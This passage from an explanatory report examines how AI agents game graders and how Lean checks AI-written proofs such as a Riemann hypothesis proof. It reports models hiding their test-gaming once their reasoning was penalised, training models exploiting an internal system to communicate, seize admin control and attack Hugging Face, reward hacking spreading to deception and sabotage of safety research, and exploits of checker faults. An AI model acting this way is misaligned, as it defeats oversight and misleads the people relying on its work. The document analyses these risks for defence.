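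The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the released model also had safety training. Training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and procedure extensively before the method worked reliably. If the method found no effect in a new model, that could mean either that the model ignores graders or that the training hadn't instilled the beliefs.

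### Penalising what the agent writes

An agent sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is about to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warned developers against penalising such statements. According to Rogero's summary of their work, using a monitor of the reasoning as part of the reward can lead models to disguise their reasoning while they continue to game the task.

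Google later saw this in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words related to gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with gaming became 26% more common in the solutions.
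- The share of gamed solutions that came with no mention of gaming rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned gaming about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause.

The 61% is the fall in suspicious words, though it is sometimes taken as the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. Suppose the model gamed 100 solutions at the start, 11 of them silently. If gaming rose by the same 26% as its telltale features, the model would have gamed 126 solutions at the end, 46 of them silently. Openly discussed cases would have fallen only from 89 to 80 and silent ones would have quadrupled, yet a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

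Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The Qwen team's monitor checked actions instead. An agent can find actions that the monitor doesn't detect, but it has less reason to stop writing about them, so people who read its reasoning may still discover what it is doing.

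### Keeping a check out of training

It is sensible to keep at least one good check out of training, so that the agent gets no reward for exploiting that check's weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues did not use the program with the correct answers to reward the agent, so they could use it to show that the judge was accepting wrong answers.

But a check can influence the result without giving any reward, because the developer may use it to decide which models to keep. Suppose a developer trains many models with different settings and discards every model that the reserved check flags:

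| Type of model | Before the check | Among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't game | 40% | 80% |
| Games in ways the check catches | 50% | 0% |
| Games in ways the check misses | 10% | 20% |

The selection helped, cutting the share of models that game from 60% to 20%. But the check detects no gaming among the models kept, so it can no longer measure how much remains. If only 5% of the original models had been honest and another 10% had gamed without being caught, two-thirds of those kept would be gaming. The same thing happens when an agent retries a hard task until an attempt passes.

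Choosing among finished models still creates much weaker pressure to fool the check than training does. If one model in 1,000 has a trick that fools the check, the chance that at least one of 20 candidates has it is only about 2%. In a training run of the size Lyu and colleagues used, an agent that games one answer in 1,000 would do so about 77 times and could earn a reward each time. The pressure from choosing among models grows if the developer changes the training data after every bad result and tries again, and after enough rounds the reserved check becomes a slow form of training.

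The developer should therefore use one check to choose the model and another, with different blind spots, to measure it. The second check could be people reading a random sample of the chosen model's work, if the developer didn't use the same kind of review to choose the model.

A check that isn't used in training can still mislead if the agent recognises it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred. Recognising a test helps an agent less when its work is judged by what happens after release, as with Meta's 60-day history of incidents and reverts.

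### Better graders and permission to game

Improving the grader is the most direct remedy, but closing one loophole may only lead the agent to another. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the empty answer that the agent had exploited first, but it exploited a different loophole only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

Rogero describes a much more serious case at OpenAI. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access and fixed the flaws, but continued the training. The fixes hadn't removed what the models had already learned, and within days they had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked the AI company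 Hugging Face.

More detailed instructions can also make a judge less accurate. The Qwen team wrote successive sets of instructions for a model that judged large programs, and measured how often it picked the program that did best on the project's tests. Accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first revised set to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% when the team added long lists of prohibitions.

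Choosing better training tasks may help as much as improving the judge. If a task's tests reject every honest solution, an agent can earn a reward only by gaming the tests, even if that rarely works. The Qwen team had a model screen out tasks whose descriptions were unclear or didn't match their tests. An agent trained on the remaining tasks did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third. Developers can also avoid tasks that an agent almost never solves honestly, though it needs some hard tasks to improve.

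Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming its tasks is allowed. This addresses a wider danger that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to game their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

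A model that has permission to game the grader is following its instructions when it does, so training doesn't reward it for disobedience. Developers can also see where the grader is weak. Rogero calls this more successful than the human-feedback training, but says researchers don't fully understand why it works. Dubiński and colleagues later found that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place and hide it until particular cues appear. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation as one defence among several.

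Permission also doesn't make the grader's verdicts more accurate. A coding agent trained this way may be less likely to sabotage other work, but if copying the published fix still earns the reward, it will learn to copy instead of finding the fault.

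## Computer-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis

Tests, reviewer models and people all accept some bad work, and an agent can learn through training which kinds they accept. Mathematics has a stricter check. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, this check confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read.

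The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all those other points lie on the line where the real part is ½.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the code at one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 12 years. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release.

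### How the community checked it

Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing and checking formal proofs. In a formal proof, every step goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write these by hand. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how tightly spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

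Most of Lean helps the author write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part. The finished proof goes to the kernel, a small program that checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks the rules. A mistake elsewhere in Lean should therefore lead to a rejected proof, not a false theorem.

The kernel's verdict answers only part of what a mathematician wants to know. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Alpöge released the proof eight days later, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the same four:

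| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem proved with a separate copy of the statement that relied only on Mathlib |
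| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

The third question matters because 17 million lines could easily contain a theorem that has the right name but states the wrong thing. To address the fourth, the checkers worked from an exported list of proof steps. The list can't run as a program, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checkers.

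Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran similar checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one when it rechecked them. A separately written checker called nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on.

Rubinstein also had Lean list the axioms the proof used, which are assumptions accepted without proof. An agent could "prove" anything by adding a convenient axiom, and the kernel would accept each step that followed from it. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

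Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so an agent from the company behind the proof helped to check it. The evidence, however, is the output of deterministic programs rather than the agent's opinion, and Rubinstein published the scripts. Others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran their own checks and reached the same verdict.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run on Rubinstein's computers. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in about 106 hours, though reading a line of Lean is much easier than understanding why it is there.

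Computers also limit how much can be checked. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, which needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, warns that separate checkers can't yet handle the libraries of over a billion lines that some people propose.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers instead of positive whole numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

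Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. Nobody can prove it, so an agent that tried would fail, and someone would probably find the mistake. But the opposite claim, that the equation has a solution, now has a valid one-line proof. An agent asked to either prove or disprove the statement could report that Fermat was wrong, and every checker would accept its proof.

A bad definition can do the same thing less visibly. Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from the eighteenth century. Suppose somebody defines a prime as a number that 1 and the number itself divide, and leaves out the condition that nothing else divides it. Every positive whole number is then "prime", and the conjecture is easy to prove:

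*n* = 1 + (*n* − 1)

The statement still reads "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", but the mistake is in a definition that could be thousands of lines away.

Additional checkers don't help with this, because they all take the definitions as given. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows this with a set of tiny files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof exposed another. The three that relied on misleading definitions or types passed every automatic check, and only reading the definitions revealed them.

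So human reviewers have to read the statement and everything it depends on, and the amount of reading varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. For the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, Buzzard found a proposed formal statement that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups falls in between. It lists the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom, describes how dozens of AI agents at a time produced a formal proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. By Buzzard's count, the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked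 the hardest of them carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false and the agents could not have proved it. This reasoning applies to errors that make a theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but not to errors that make it weaker, such as a definition that covers too much, because those make the proof easier.

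In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. In one case it proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

The simplest protection is for someone other than the agent to write the statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude had no opportunity to make it easier. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof could make the statement easier to prove, just as a coding agent that writes its own tests could make them easier to pass.

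### Faults in the checker

An agent could also look for a fault in the kernel that lets it prove something false. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on such a fault (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

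The disproof was invalid, but it was built to exploit faults in two checkers, and both accepted it. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. A week-old copy of nanoda made that check but had a different fault, which its developers had fixed only days earlier.

If two checkers have unrelated faults, an accidental error will almost never trigger both. That calculation does not hold when someone searches for a proof that triggers both, because they need to find only one. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's fault because its author had modelled that part on the kernel.

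Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura's report two days later weakens this objection to separate checkers. OpenAI had helped search the kernel for more faults, and an up-to-date nanoda caught every one. Those faults came from a deliberate search, though, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in ordinary use.

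After an earlier kernel fault, Lean's 22 July release notes (2026) advised people to check possibly dishonest proofs with comparator, a tool that compares the theorem with a trusted statement. Lean's next release notes acknowledged that the fault behind the Collatz proof could get past comparator too.

Lean's developers fixed the fault within an hour of the report and later added stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that exports a proof and checks it with the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can do. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is con-leche translated into a different programming language, in case there is a fault in the software that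 turns con-leche into a running program. Both accepted the Riemann proof.

The proof that con-leche is sound relies on the official Lean kernel, which is slightly circular. A fault in the kernel could in principle have let that proof through even if it were wrong. But this would matter only if the other checkers also missed the fault and con-leche were wrong in a way that affected the proof in question.

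No agent seems to have tried this without being told to. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had seen only publicity stunts made to look like it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because agents have readily tampered with weaker checks. A model trained with Lean as the grader would also have far more chances to find a fault in it, so training runs need current versions of several checkers at least as much as mathematicians do.

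### What a panel of experts adds

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. It gave the material to five physicists and mathematicians rather than publishing the proof at once. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI asked these outside experts to understand and verify the work, explain it, check which earlier results it used, and decide how to release it.

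The proof was written in Lean, so the panel didn't need to check each step. In early November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and the theorem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal account. Their 25 November report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), identified the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

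The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem shows that something with certain properties exists. If the list of properties is too short, a different and simpler object might also satisfy it. The panel wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. Mathematicians had agreed in advance on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Yang–Mills statement was proposed by OpenAI, which wanted its result accepted, and it took experts in the field to see what was missing.

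The panel also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. A kernel can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea, and it can't explain a proof either. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof with AI help. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and included a survey of the published results that the Lean code uses, but it still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

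Panels are slow. If one spent a month on each of OpenAI's 722 papers, one after another, it would need 60 years. This panel didn't control the release for long. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that it put the first proof online around 10 November, with part of the material missing. After complaints about the delay, it released everything else on 25 November, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short check before release is valuable, but they decided that physicists as a whole should set such a policy.

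Some of Lean's leading users worry about the same imbalance. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. If an AI-written library contained thousands of definitions that no one had read, doubts about those definitions would extend to every later theorem that used them.

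### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. A held-out test tries some inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. For a program that sorts a list, the specification, meaning the exact description of what the program must do, needs only two conditions:

- The output is in order.
- The output contains the same items as the input, the same number of times.

If the author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. An agent could prove that program correct without any dishonest step.

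Con-leche is one of the best examples of verified software written by an agent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision. Breitner first had Claude build a different design, which justified each step as it ran, but abandoned it after some weeks because it was too slow for practical use. The finished checker checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

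Con-leche has a short specification, which requires everything it accepts to be consistent with set theory. This rules out only false accepts, so a useless checker that rejected every proof would also meet it. Running con-leche on Mathlib provides evidence that it accepts valid proofs, so even here an ordinary test complements the proof that the checker meets its specification.

A proof also covers only the part of the system that its authors described. For example, a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original does not limit how much memory a malicious file can use up. In April 2026, bumbledraven (2026) started an online discussion of a test on a compression library that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The tester found two bugs, neither of them in the proved code. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification did not cover. The other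 was in the software that runs Lean programs.

Companies report useful results on small, critical components. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how proofs about parts of a blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, reports a defect found while verifying Linux code that reads untrusted data. Both companies are describing their own work, so these examples show what the method can do but not how often it succeeds.

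There seem to be no published figures for how much of the effort goes into specifications when agents write the proofs. Line counts are a poor substitute, because the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups take up only about one line for every 7,700 lines of proof, yet they are the part that still needs an expert's time. As agents reduce the human work needed for proofs, specifications will make up a growing share of the human work that remains, even if they take no longer to write.

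Most of the work that organisations give to agents has no such specification. A complete specification for a bug fix in a large program would have to describe everything users already rely on, and could be longer than the program. Success in making a sign-up page clearer or summarising ten reports fairly depends on how people react or on judgements that nobody knows how to write as formulas. Even the detailed criteria that Cognition's maintainers wrote for code changes fall well short of a complete specification.

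Organisations can still prove individual properties. A bank could require a proof that no transfer exceeds the account's balance, while tests and people check whether the rest of the program does what customers need. The bank's engineers should choose that property and write it down themselves, because an agent that earns approval for completed proofs has a reason to pick properties that are easy to prove.
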